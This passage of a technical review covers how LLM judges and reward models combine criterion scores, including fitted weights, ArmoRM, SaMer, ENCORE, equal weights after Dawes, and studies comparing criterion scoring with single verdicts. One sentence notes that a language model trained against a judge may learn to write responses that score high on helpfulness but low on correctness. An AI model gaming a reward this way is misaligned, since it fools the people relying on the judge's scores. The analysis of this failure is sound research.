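The criterion scores stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. Let P be the model's probability that people prefer A to B, and let d_k be A's score minus B's on criterion k. If people chose A, a training step changes the weight w_k in proportion to (1 − P)d_k. The weight rises if A scored higher on that criterion, and it rises most when the model gave A a low probability. This is logistic regression without a constant term, which isn't needed because swapping A and B should turn a probability of P into 1 − P.

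Suppose a developer has 200 choices between pairs of responses.

| Pairs | A's lead in accuracy | A's lead in clarity | Times people chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

Only the first row contains information about the accuracy weight. The best fit has σ(w) = 0.8, so the weight is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The clarity weight is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. One point of accuracy counts as much as 3.4 points of clarity. If A leads a new pair by one point in accuracy but trails by two in clarity, the weighted difference is 1.39 − 0.81 = 0.58, and the model predicts that 64% of people will choose A.

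Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the model's confidence but not its rankings. The fit also adjusts for scale, so a criterion whose scores are half as spread out gets twice the weight. If people had chosen the more accurate response all 100 times, the accuracy weight would grow without limit, so developers usually add a penalty for large weights.

### When the data can't determine the weights

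If the scores on two criteria always differ by the same amount, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. For example, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all give the same predictions.

A strong but imperfect correlation between criteria causes a milder form of the problem. The table shows approximate standard errors for two weights fitted to 1,000 choices. The estimates apply when most choices are close calls and the differences on each criterion have a standard deviation of 1. The last column uses a correlation of 0.943, the value for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

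| Quantity | Uncorrelated criteria | Correlation of 0.943 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Difference between the weights | 0.09 | 0.37 |

With the high correlation, an estimated weight of 0.2 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.6. The predictions are barely less accurate, because they depend almost entirely on the sum of the weights, which the data determine well.

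The uncertainty in the individual weights matters if someone reads them as a record of what people value. It also matters if helpfulness and correctness scores stop being correlated. A language model trained against the judge may start to write responses that score high on helpfulness and low on correctness, and how the judge ranks them then depends on the individual weights.

### ArmoRM: different weights for every prompt

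Wang and colleagues designed ArmoRM to set new weights for each prompt, so that safety can count for more when a prompt is risky than when it is about mathematics.

The backbone is a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. Of the 19 heads, five predict HelpSteer's attributes, five predict UltraFeedback's and five predict attributes from a dataset about code. One predicts whether a response is safe, and three predict general quality scores from other datasets.

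Most of the heads gave higher scores to longer answers, so ArmoRM corrects every score for verbosity:

r_k′ = r_k − λ_k r_verbosity

Wang and colleagues chose each λ_k so that the corrected score had a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses. With Pearson correlation, λ_k would be the correlation between the original score and verbosity, multiplied by the score's standard deviation and divided by verbosity's. For example, if helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2, verbosity has a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.5, then λ_k is 1. A response with 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.60 for verbosity then gets 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and one with 0.75 and 0.50 gets 0.25, so the less verbose response now ranks higher.

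The correction removes the whole average association between length and quality scores, including any part that exists because longer answers are better. It guarantees zero correlation only for responses like those in UltraFeedback.

The gating network then sets the weights. It takes the backbone's representation of the prompt, passes it through three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and produces one number z_k per head. A softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1:

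g_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_19))

The overall score is the sum of g_k r_k′. Two responses to the same prompt share the same weights, so comparing them amounts to using a fixed weighted sum. The network adds little computation because the backbone has to process the prompt anyway.

To train the gating network, Wang and colleagues froze everything else and used the Bradley–Terry loss with a learned multiplier β:

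P(chosen preferred) = σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected))

The multiplier is needed because the overall scores lie close together. A lead of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.502 without the multiplier and 0.73 with it at its starting value, β = 100. Training took 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or roughly ten passes over about a million pairs from ten preference datasets.

The table compares ArmoRM on RewardBench with the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone.

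| Category | Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Harder chat questions | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The 90.4% given earlier for ArmoRM leaves out the older test sets and uses a slightly lower safety score.

Wang and colleagues credit the 5.4-point gain to the 19 heads and the gating network. But ArmoRM was also trained on nearly 600,000 rated responses and about a million preference pairs after the Bradley–Terry model was finished. The pairs included 80,000 from a dataset of step-by-step mathematical solutions and 50,000 about code, which may explain part of the large gain in reasoning. Isolating the gating network's effect would require comparing it with a plain mean of the same heads and with a single new head trained on the same pairs. The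 paper reports neither comparison.

The weights are also harder to interpret than the design suggests. In a blog post about ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three largest weights for the prompt "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?": code complexity (0.199), verbosity (−0.109) and instruction following (0.079). The code-complexity head learned only from answers to programming questions, so its score for a list of synonyms has no clear meaning. The training loss rewards correct rankings, so a score that improves them can get a large weight even when its label is meaningless.

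### Choosing the criteria as well as the weights

ArmoRM used the criteria that its training datasets already labeled. In *SaMer*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead chose criteria for each kind of task. Three graduate students considered 36 kinds of task, such as creative writing and medical advice, and picked the relevant criteria for each from a list of 42. GPT-4o then compared 135,402 pairs of responses on the criteria for their task and recorded a winner or a tie for each criterion.

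SaMer puts three small networks on ArmoRM's frozen backbone. One predicts which criteria apply to the prompt, one scores the response on each criterion, and one sets each criterion's weight. SaMer trains the scoring network on comparisons, using a loss that is zero once the better response leads by at least 0.3 points. For ties, the loss pulls the two scores together. It trains the weighting network in the same way, using the overall preference label.

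The learned weights look sensible. Creativity gets the most weight for creative writing, while logic and accuracy get the most for mathematics. But the results are mixed. The first row of the table is a Pearson correlation, and the other rows are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | ArmoRM | SaMer |
|---|---|---|
| FLASK (human ratings) | 0.359 | 0.515 |
| Auto-J (human choices) | 76.7 | 77.7 |
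| AlpacaEval (GPT-4's choices) | 76.7 | 81.4 |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 93.0 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst pairs | 77.2 | 54.4 |
| LLMBar, Neighbor pairs | 67.2 | 86.6 |

LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the response that follows the instruction, and the last two rows use pairs designed to mislead the judge. On one of these sets, SaMer does little better than guessing. SaMer differs from ArmoRM in its criteria, training data and weights, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. SaMer's main weakness is that its criterion labels represent GPT-4o's preferences, so people had little influence on what each score means.

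### Weights from the spread of the scores

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without fitting them to preferences at all. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the scale:

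H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_m log p_m)

ENCORE gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H = −Σ p_j log p_j is the entropy of the rule's scores and p_j is the share of responses that got the j-th possible score. It gives less weight to rules with higher entropy because they were worse at picking the response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93.

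On a five-point scale, a rule that gives every score equally often has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives one score 90% of the time and another 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and gets 1.9 times the first rule's weight. No rule on that scale can get more than about 2.2 times the weight of another, so ENCORE's weights stay fairly close to equal.

The study compares several ways of weighting the same heads. On RewardBench's safety questions, equal weights scored 85.5%, a gating network like ArmoRM's scored 86.0% and ENCORE scored 88.5%. But most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights came from one of the five safety tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%.

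Entropy is a doubtful measure of reliability. A rule that gives every response the same score has an entropy of zero and gets the highest weight, although it can't distinguish between responses. In HelpSteer2, the method would probably favor coherence, whose ratings are noisy and bunched near the top of the scale.

Li and colleagues also prove that a rule with maximum entropy gets almost no weight when the weights are fitted to preferences. However, they assume that such a rule doesn't score preferred responses higher than rejected ones, and the result follows from this assumption rather than from the entropy. A rule could use all five scores equally often and still score the preferred response higher in every pair. The correlation across ten safety rules may not hold for other kinds of criteria.

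### How much learning adds to a plain mean

Studies that combine the same scores in different ways give the fairest test of learned weights. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) combines existing metrics and reward models instead of criterion heads. One version searches for the weights of a weighted sum by Bayesian optimization. It tries some weights, measures how well the result agrees with people, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which weights to try next. Another version uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it can represent rules that no weighted sum can.

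In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model judges score 2,000 responses, each judge on a different criterion. The target scores came from a language model playing one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, chosen at random for each response. The researchers then trained two rules for combining the judges' scores. The additive rule, f_1(s_1) + … + f_10(s_10), learns a separate curve for each criterion, so a rise from 1 to 2 can count more than a rise from 3 to 4. The other rule is a small neural network, which can also learn how criteria interact.

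The table includes the gating network from the ENCORE study. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order as the human ratings minus the share in the opposite order. R² is the share of the variance in the target scores that the rule explains.

| What the rule combines | Measure | Equal weights | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safety heads (Li et al.) | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.0% |
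| Reward models (Winata et al.) | RewardBench accuracy | 92.5% | 92.9–93.5% |
| Translation metrics (Winata et al.) | Average correlation | 0.824 | 0.819–0.825 |
| Question-answering metrics (Winata et al.) | Kendall's correlation | 0.449 | 0.512–0.536 |
| Ten criterion judges (Sprejer et al.) | R² | 0.498 | 0.575–0.578 |

Learning the weights helped most for the question-answering metrics, which differed widely in quality. The best single metric reached 0.494, higher than the equal-weight average, because the weak metrics lowered the average. The translation metrics and reward models included several strong ones, so there was less to gain from weighting them. For readers interested in criteria, the main weakness of Winata and colleagues' study is that most of the components are overall quality scores. The learned weights are also a poor guide to importance, because the search often dropped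 one of two highly correlated metrics, such as two versions of the word-overlap metric ROUGE.

The gain in the last row is smaller than it looks. Sprejer and colleagues also tested a learned linear baseline, which reached 0.544. As they describe it, this baseline only fits a line to the plain mean, so it would rank responses exactly as the mean does. In that case, more than half of the improvement comes from putting the scores on the right scale. The study also used no human ratings, which is a greater weakness, because the results only show how well one set of language-model scores predicts another.

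SMORM's learned weights, by contrast, beat a plain mean by about nine points. One likely reason is that its five criteria include verbosity, and a plain mean gives verbose responses a higher score. Even a rough rule that subtracted the verbosity score instead of adding it might have recovered some of the difference.

### The case for equal weights

The classic argument for equal weights comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. He called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are statistically optimal and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the outcomes in four studies.

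| Outcome | Human judges | Weights copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights outperformed fitted weights in every study except the psychiatric one, which had 861 patients and 11 measurements, or 78 patients per measurement. The study of grades had only nine students per measurement. Dawes estimated that fitted weights start to do better at about 15 to 20 observations per measurement.

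Equal weights work only if someone chooses relevant measurements, puts them on a common scale and knows whether a higher value of each is better. Even the random weights in the table had the correct signs.

Equal weights also do well because different weights often give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. At HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness, the two sums would correlate at more than 0.99. But the choice of weights can still matter when a judge has to choose between two responses. If the scores are normally distributed, the two sums put about 20% of random pairs in opposite orders when X and Y are uncorrelated, and about 4% at HelpSteer2's correlation.

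The column of weights copied from the judges is especially relevant because fitting weights to human preferences is much the same procedure. The copied weights did better than the judges because a formula, unlike a person, applies the same policy every time. But they beat random weights with the right signs only in the psychiatric study, and only by 0.01.

Dawes could check the predictions against an outside outcome, such as grades. Judge models are usually evaluated against people's choices, which favors weights fitted to those choices. Better agreement with people doesn't show that the weights make the judge better at identifying accurate or safe responses.

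Plain averages can also rank responses well. Two recent judges, ProbeRM and the diffusion-based DRM, average their criterion scores and outscored ArmoRM in their developers' tests, although those tests don't isolate the effect of averaging.

### When learned weights should win

Learning a single set of weights for a few criteria doesn't take much data. By Dawes's rule of thumb, five criteria need 75 to 100 observations, and preference datasets usually contain thousands. But a choice carries less information than a numerical outcome. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, 1,000 choices aren't enough to reliably distinguish weights of 0.3 and 0.4 on uncorrelated criteria, but 10,000 are.

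Prompt-dependent weights help more when the importance of a criterion changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of all prompts ask for calculations and half ask for poems. Response A is always one point more accurate, and response B is always one point more stylish. People choose A for 90% of the calculations and 10% of the poems. Over all prompts, they choose A half the time, so a fixed rule fitted to these choices weights both criteria equally and gives A and B the same score. A gating network that recognizes requests for poems could predict people's choices 90% of the time.

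That flexibility also makes overfitting easier. ArmoRM's gating network has about 6.3 million weights, compared with 19 for a fixed weighted sum. If one dataset's prompts have a certain style and its annotators liked long answers, the network may learn to favor long answers for prompts in that style, even when they come from other people. The risk is greatest with few preference pairs, many correlated criteria, or users who differ from the annotators. Developers can also overfit by tuning weights on the benchmark they report, as happened to a small extent with the HelpSteer2 weights.

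A developer can check for overfitting by holding out whole datasets or groups of annotators, and by comparing the learned rule with a plain mean of the same scores. Refitting the weights on random samples of the data shows how much they vary. If they vary a lot while accuracy stays the same, the individual weights mean little.

*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a blog post that borrows Dawes's title, suggests a compromise between equal and fitted weights. Each weight is w_k = a × g_k, where a is shared and each g_k has a normal prior with mean 1 and a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. With little data the weights stay almost equal, but strong evidence can make them differ. The post presents this as an untested idea, though it is closely related to the penalties that statisticians routinely use to keep fitted weights stable. It would suit a judge whose criteria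 all affect overall quality in the same direction.

### Whose preferences the weights encode

Weights fitted to a mixed group's preferences may not describe anyone in it. Suppose 60% of annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2, and 40% care only about clarity, also with a weight of 2. When one response is a point more accurate and the two are equally clear, 73% of all annotators choose it. When it is a point clearer and the two are equally accurate, 65% do. Fitting these choices gives weights of about 0.99 for accuracy and 0.63 for clarity, which match neither group. If response A is a point more accurate and response B is a point clearer, a judge using these weights always picks A, although the second group would choose B 88% of the time.

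The makeup of the training data therefore matters as much as the fitting method. More than half of the pairs used to train ArmoRM's gating network came from UltraFeedback and the Prometheus 2 data, which GPT-4 labeled, so the weights the network gives the criteria largely reflect GPT-4's preferences.

Another approach is to learn different weights for different people. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) collected 741 sets of ratings from 24 professional annotators, who judged synthetic conversations about technical support. Each set answered nine questions, one about overall satisfaction and eight about criteria such as conciseness and the quality of citations. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, one at a time. A small network then used GPT-3.5's probabilities for every possible answer to predict each annotator's ratings. In every layer, the network adds weights specific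 to the annotator to weights that all annotators share.

The researchers tested it on 223 real conversations, which 13 of the same annotators rated from 1 to 4. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's expected score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Personal network, satisfaction question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
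| Shared network, all nine questions | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Personal network, all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Both the extra criteria and the personal weights seem to help, but the errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the synthetic conversations, the full method had an error of 0.40, compared with 0.82 for always predicting the average rating. A reduction that large implies a correlation of at least 0.87, but the paper reports a correlation of 0.40. Both figures could be right if the paper calculated correlations separately for each annotator. In that case, most of the improvement would come from learning how generously each annotator scores, which doesn't improve the ranking of responses for that person.

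The method's main weakness is that it needs ratings from every person whose preferences it predicts, and it learned from about 31 conversations per annotator on a single topic. Hashemi and colleagues point out that someone has to decide whose predicted scores to use. They suggest averaging the predicted scores of a group of trusted judges. Lawyers searching for evidence might instead take the highest predicted score, so that they review every document that any one of them would consider relevant.

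Equal weights may be the easiest to accept when people can't agree on weights, but they aren't neutral. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers agreed on three criteria (stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders) but not on their importance, so researchers weighted all three equally, and the city council accepted the resulting choice. But the ballistics experts' ratings for injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave two thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single criterion.

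## Does scoring by criterion agree with people better than a single verdict?

A developer who only needs to know which response is better could skip the separate scores and ask the judge for a single verdict. Separate scores agree with people better than a single verdict in some studies and worse in others. The reason is often unclear, because most studies change several things at once.

### Three changes and how to test each one

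Moving from a single verdict to criterion scores usually involves three changes: the judge sees a list of criteria, it grades the responses on each one, and a formula replaces its overall verdict. A researcher could separate their effects by having one judge compare the same pairs of responses in four ways.

| Version | Judge sees criteria | Judge grades each criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
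| Plain verdict | No | No | Judge |
| Criteria shown | Yes | No | Judge |
| Criteria graded | Yes | Yes | Judge |
| Verdict computed | Yes | Yes | Formula |

Each row makes one change to the row above it, so the difference in agreement with people measures the effect of that change. For the last step, both verdicts should come from the same output. The judge grades every criterion and names a winner, and the researcher calculates the other verdict from the grades.

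Grading each criterion also makes the judge write more before it decides, so a fair test would include a version in which the judge gives reasons of similar length without grades. The researcher should also choose the formula for combining the grades before looking at the human labels.

Every version judges the same pairs, so a comparison of two versions depends only on the pairs where their verdicts differ. Suppose grading corrects the verdict on 60 of 1,000 pairs and makes it wrong on 40. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, which is (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2 standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance.

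### The corporate assistant study

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, used a design close to this one. They were building a language model for a company platform with more than 200 internal applications and needed a judge that agreed with their expert annotators. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of responses to open-ended requests for summarization and content generation. Another model wrote a checklist of objective and subjective criteria for each request.

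In the computed version, a response that fails any objective criterion loses. The subjective criteria determine the winner only if neither response fails an objective one. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority of three annotators.

| Version | Summarization | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Criteria shown | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Criteria graded, judge decides | 0.58 | 0.79 |
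| Criteria graded, verdict computed | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Showing the judge the criteria helped a little on both tasks. Also asking it for grades raised kappa by 0.24 on content generation but lowered it by 0.10 on summarization. Replacing the judge's verdict with one computed from the grades lowered kappa on both tasks, by 0.05 and 0.09. The computed version used a different prompt, so the grades may have differed too.

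The kappas are averages over three runs, and in each run the judge saw every pair in both orders. Tsymboi and colleagues don't give the number of pairs alongside these results, but their combined averages imply that about two thirds came from summarization. If there were few pairs, the smaller differences could be due to chance. With 100 pairs per task and two equally common verdicts, the rise from 0.49 to 0.79 would be about 2.8 standard errors, but the rise from 0.61 to 0.68 would be only 0.65.

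The main problem seems to be the judge's grades rather than the formula. The annotators had also graded every criterion, and when Tsymboi and colleagues applied the same formula to those grades, the results agreed with the human consensus with a kappa of 0.85 on summarization and 0.87 on content generation. However, each annotator gave both the grades and an overall verdict, so a general impression may have made the human grades fit the verdict unusually well.

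The subjective criteria mattered much more for content generation than for summarization. With only the objective criteria, the formula reached 0.72 on summarization but 0.49 on content generation. If objective criteria settle most choices between summaries, one mistaken "fail" from the judge can reverse the result, which may be why grading hurt on summarization.

For classification and information extraction, the researchers had the judge check responses against human-verified reference answers instead of criteria, and kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures agreement about which response is better and the second measures agreement about which answers are correct. Still, when a task has a correct answer, a reference may improve agreement with people more than a checklist does.

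### Agreement on each criterion

Studies can also test whether judges agree with people about the criteria themselves. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. Machine learning experts compared its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison.

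The table shows how often three AI judges matched the experts' majority, with kappa in brackets. The last column shows how often the individual experts preferred the trained model's plan.

| Criterion | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Experts prefer trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 83.6% (0.33) | 83.8% (0.26) | 78.0% (−0.09) | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 80.5% (0.32) | 77.3% (0.03) | 69.6% (0.05) | 72.5% |
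| Clear to execute | 65.8% (0.33) | 50.0% (0.09) | 64.1% (0.22) | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 70.9% (0.23) | 62.8% (0.16) | 73.3% (0.20) | 36.4% |
| Predicted outcomes | 78.6% (0.41) | 75.6% (0.01) | 55.4% (−0.05) | 73.4% |
| Overall preference | 75.3% (0.44) | 73.9% (0.27) | 50.0% (0.08) | 70.0% |

Judge models agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether a plan addresses the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether it is clear to execute. Experts usually preferred the trained model's plan on requirements, so a judge that always picked that plan would agree with them about 77% of the time. Their preferences on clarity were closer to evenly split. After correction for chance using kappa, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts equally well on both criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them more on clarity. These results don't consistently support Goel and colleagues' explanation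 for the gap, that judges and people agree more on objective criteria.

All three judges agreed with the experts at least as well on the overall preference as they did on average over the five criteria. For GPT-5-Thinking, the kappa was 0.44 for the overall preference and averaged 0.32 over the criteria. The overall kappas have margins of error of about 0.2, so this difference could be due to chance. The study doesn't test a verdict computed from the five choices, which might be more accurate than the individual choices if their errors partly cancel out.

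Agreement was worse on the detailed checklists, which had ten items for each research goal. The judges agreed with the experts on 89–98% of the items the experts considered unmet, but on only 22–49% of those they considered met. Bad criteria can't explain much of this, since the experts rated 84% of the items as necessary for a good plan.

The judges applied a stricter standard than the experts, though. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges had to reject it if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified. This strictness would badly distort the results of a formula that rejects any plan with an unmet item.

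### When the criteria conflict

A judge that gives every criterion the same general score can look accurate when one response is better in every way. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference) is a harder test, with 425 prompts that include images and 1,425 human labels for which of two responses is better on a given criterion. On 315 of the prompts, each response is better on at least one criterion. For example, one response may be short and correct, while the other describes the image in more detail but makes a small mistake.

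Nine doctoral students spent 289 hours on the labels, with three of them judging each pair. Their agreement (average kappa) was 0.72 on open-ended tasks, such as describing an image, and 0.81 on reasoning tasks. The researchers then tested 25 models, asking each about one criterion at a time.

| Result for o4-mini | Open-ended | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per criterion | 69.7% | 80.9% |
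| Right on every criterion of a prompt | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| Right on both of two conflicting criteria | 43.1% | 65.8% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest share of prompts with every criterion right, but it still made at least one mistake on about two thirds of the open-ended prompts. This rate is high because a judge has to get several criteria right on each prompt, an average of 3.3 on the open-ended tasks and 3.4 on the reasoning tasks. If mistakes were independent, a judge with a per-criterion accuracy of 69.7% on open-ended tasks and 80.9% on reasoning tasks would make no mistakes on about 30% of open-ended prompts and 49% of reasoning prompts, slightly less than o4-mini achieved.

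When two criteria favored different responses, o4-mini was right on both 43.1% of the time on open-ended tasks. If its mistakes on the two criteria were independent, that figure would be about 49%, and the figure for reasoning tasks would be 65%. The shortfall on open-ended tasks suggests that the judge tends to favor one response overall. Even the judges most sensitive to such conflicts picked the same response on every criterion for about a third of the open-ended prompts with a conflict, although they were asked about each criterion separately.

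Training on overall preferences doesn't reliably help. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on both criteria in 17.3% of open-ended conflicts. Two judges trained from that model, UnifiedReward and R1-Reward, got 8.4% and 20.4%. Flipping a coin for each criterion would give 25%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that judges need training on separate criteria.

These percentages understate how well judges do on ordinary prompts, because the researchers discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality and mostly kept pairs with conflicts. *Multi-Crit* also has no overall human preference for each pair, so it can show whether a judge follows a criterion, but not whether combining the criterion scores would predict people's choices better than a single verdict.

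### When criteria make no difference or do harm

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the largest drop. They had language models write yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, check both responses against them, and choose the response with the higher weighted total. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. PPE contains about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote. The JudgeBench figures cover 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

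| Version | GPT-4o, PPE | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 67.1 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 57.4 |
| Criteria written from the prompt | 55.2 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 41.5 |
| Criteria written with sample answers | 64.7 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 56.0 |
| Refined criteria, equal weights | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
| Refined criteria, adjusted weights | 73.7 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 64.8 |

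With criteria written from the prompt alone, agreement with people fell by 11.9 points for GPT-4o and 10.2 for Llama. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. But noise alone should push accuracy toward 50%, and on JudgeBench it fell below 50%. Ties may partly explain this, if the study counted them as errors. If two responses each have an independent 80% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, they meet the same number, and so tie, 27% of the time. With twenty criteria and a 50% chance of meeting each, they tie 13% of the time.

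The refinement procedure would reduce ties in this way. It starts with eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, which raises the average number of criteria on JudgeBench from 7.4 to about 20. It also removes duplicates and drops criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The refined criteria beat the plain verdict on PPE by 6.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.0 for Llama. However, the plain judge didn't see the sample answers, so part of the gain may come from that extra information.

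*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges with six ways of writing checklists. The judge answered each item and then gave its own verdict, so no formula combined the answers. The paper also tested using a checklist only when the judge gave inconsistent verdicts over repeated attempts without one.

On 885 pairs of responses, this selective use of checklists led to a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist. On 250 responses that people had scored from 1 to 5, it led to no significant improvement. No method of writing checklists was best in every case. Many items that didn't help the judge match human scores still resembled criteria that people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scores were inconsistent. Consistent with this, the experts'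 scores on the 250 responses correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

Better wording may not solve the problem either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split a set of criteria into smaller parts, measured how often five judges disagreed on each part, and rewrote selected parts. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. *RubricBench* (2026) compared criteria written by people with criteria that the judges wrote themselves. The judges were less accurate with their own criteria, and extra computation didn't close the gap.

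### Why criterion scores can miss what people prefer

**Missing criteria.** A formula can't account for a quality that nobody listed. A similar problem arises when a judge splits an answer into claims, because the list of claims doesn't include what the answer omits. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judges had to decide whether a reference text fully supported an answer, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partially supported. On questions with several correct answers, GPT-4.1 was right 56.5% of the time when it checked each claim and 72.0% when it judged the answer as a whole.

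Listing the claims in the reference instead, and checking whether the answer covered them, raised accuracy to 93.3%. In a test with common misconceptions, where the fault was a false claim rather than an omission, checking the answer's claims worked slightly better than judging it as a whole. Zhang constructed these labels by rule, for example by cutting a list of answers in half. On 60 examples he labeled himself by a looser standard, checking the answer's claims beat the overall judgment for every judge. The better method therefore depends on how much the people whose judgments are used as the standard care about completeness.

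**Double counting.** If a checklist has separate items for detail, coverage and thoroughness but only one for accuracy, a long answer with an error can win by three to one. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−(w·μ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favors the right response, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. With equal weights, K equally good criteria whose errors have a correlation of ρ are as informative as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten criteria are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are as informative as 1.9. With the factor collapse described earlier, adding more criteria would therefore help little.

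The adjusted weights in the table reduce the influence of correlated criteria. Compared with equal weights, they added 2.5 points on PPE for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama. The bound assumes that every criterion favors the right response more often than not, but criteria written by a model may not do so.

Averaging scores across criteria reduces the effect of independent errors, but if a rule rejects a response for failing any criterion, each added criterion makes a wrongful rejection more likely. Suppose a response meets five objective criteria and the judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each. The chance of a wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten criteria, it is about 40%. A judge that gives an overall verdict after grading the criteria can disregard a doubtful failure, which the rule doesn't allow.

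A weighted sum of criterion scores can't represent some preferences. Suppose people like detail in a correct answer but dislike it in a wrong one, because it makes the error more convincing. A weighted sum gives detail the same weight in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Learning the weights can't fix this unless the formula also includes a term for the combination of accuracy and detail.

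Majority votes on each criterion can conflict with the majority's overall verdict even when every person follows the same simple rule. Suppose three people reject any response that is inaccurate or unsafe. The first considers a response inaccurate but safe, the second considers it unsafe but accurate, and the third finds no fault. Two of the three call it accurate and two call it safe, yet two reject it. A judge that matched the majority on both criteria would accept it. Tsymboi and colleagues avoided this problem in their human data by applying the formula to each annotator's grades before taking the majority.

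Many judge models check each response separately, although people choose between two responses by comparing them. If both responses meet a criterion, yes-or-no grades don't show which one meets it better. *CriterAlign* (2026), which predicts people's preferences between pieces of code, therefore has the judge compare the responses on each criterion. Because a judge may favor whichever response comes first, the method also checks whether each comparison gives the same result when the order is swapped.

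### What the test sets can show

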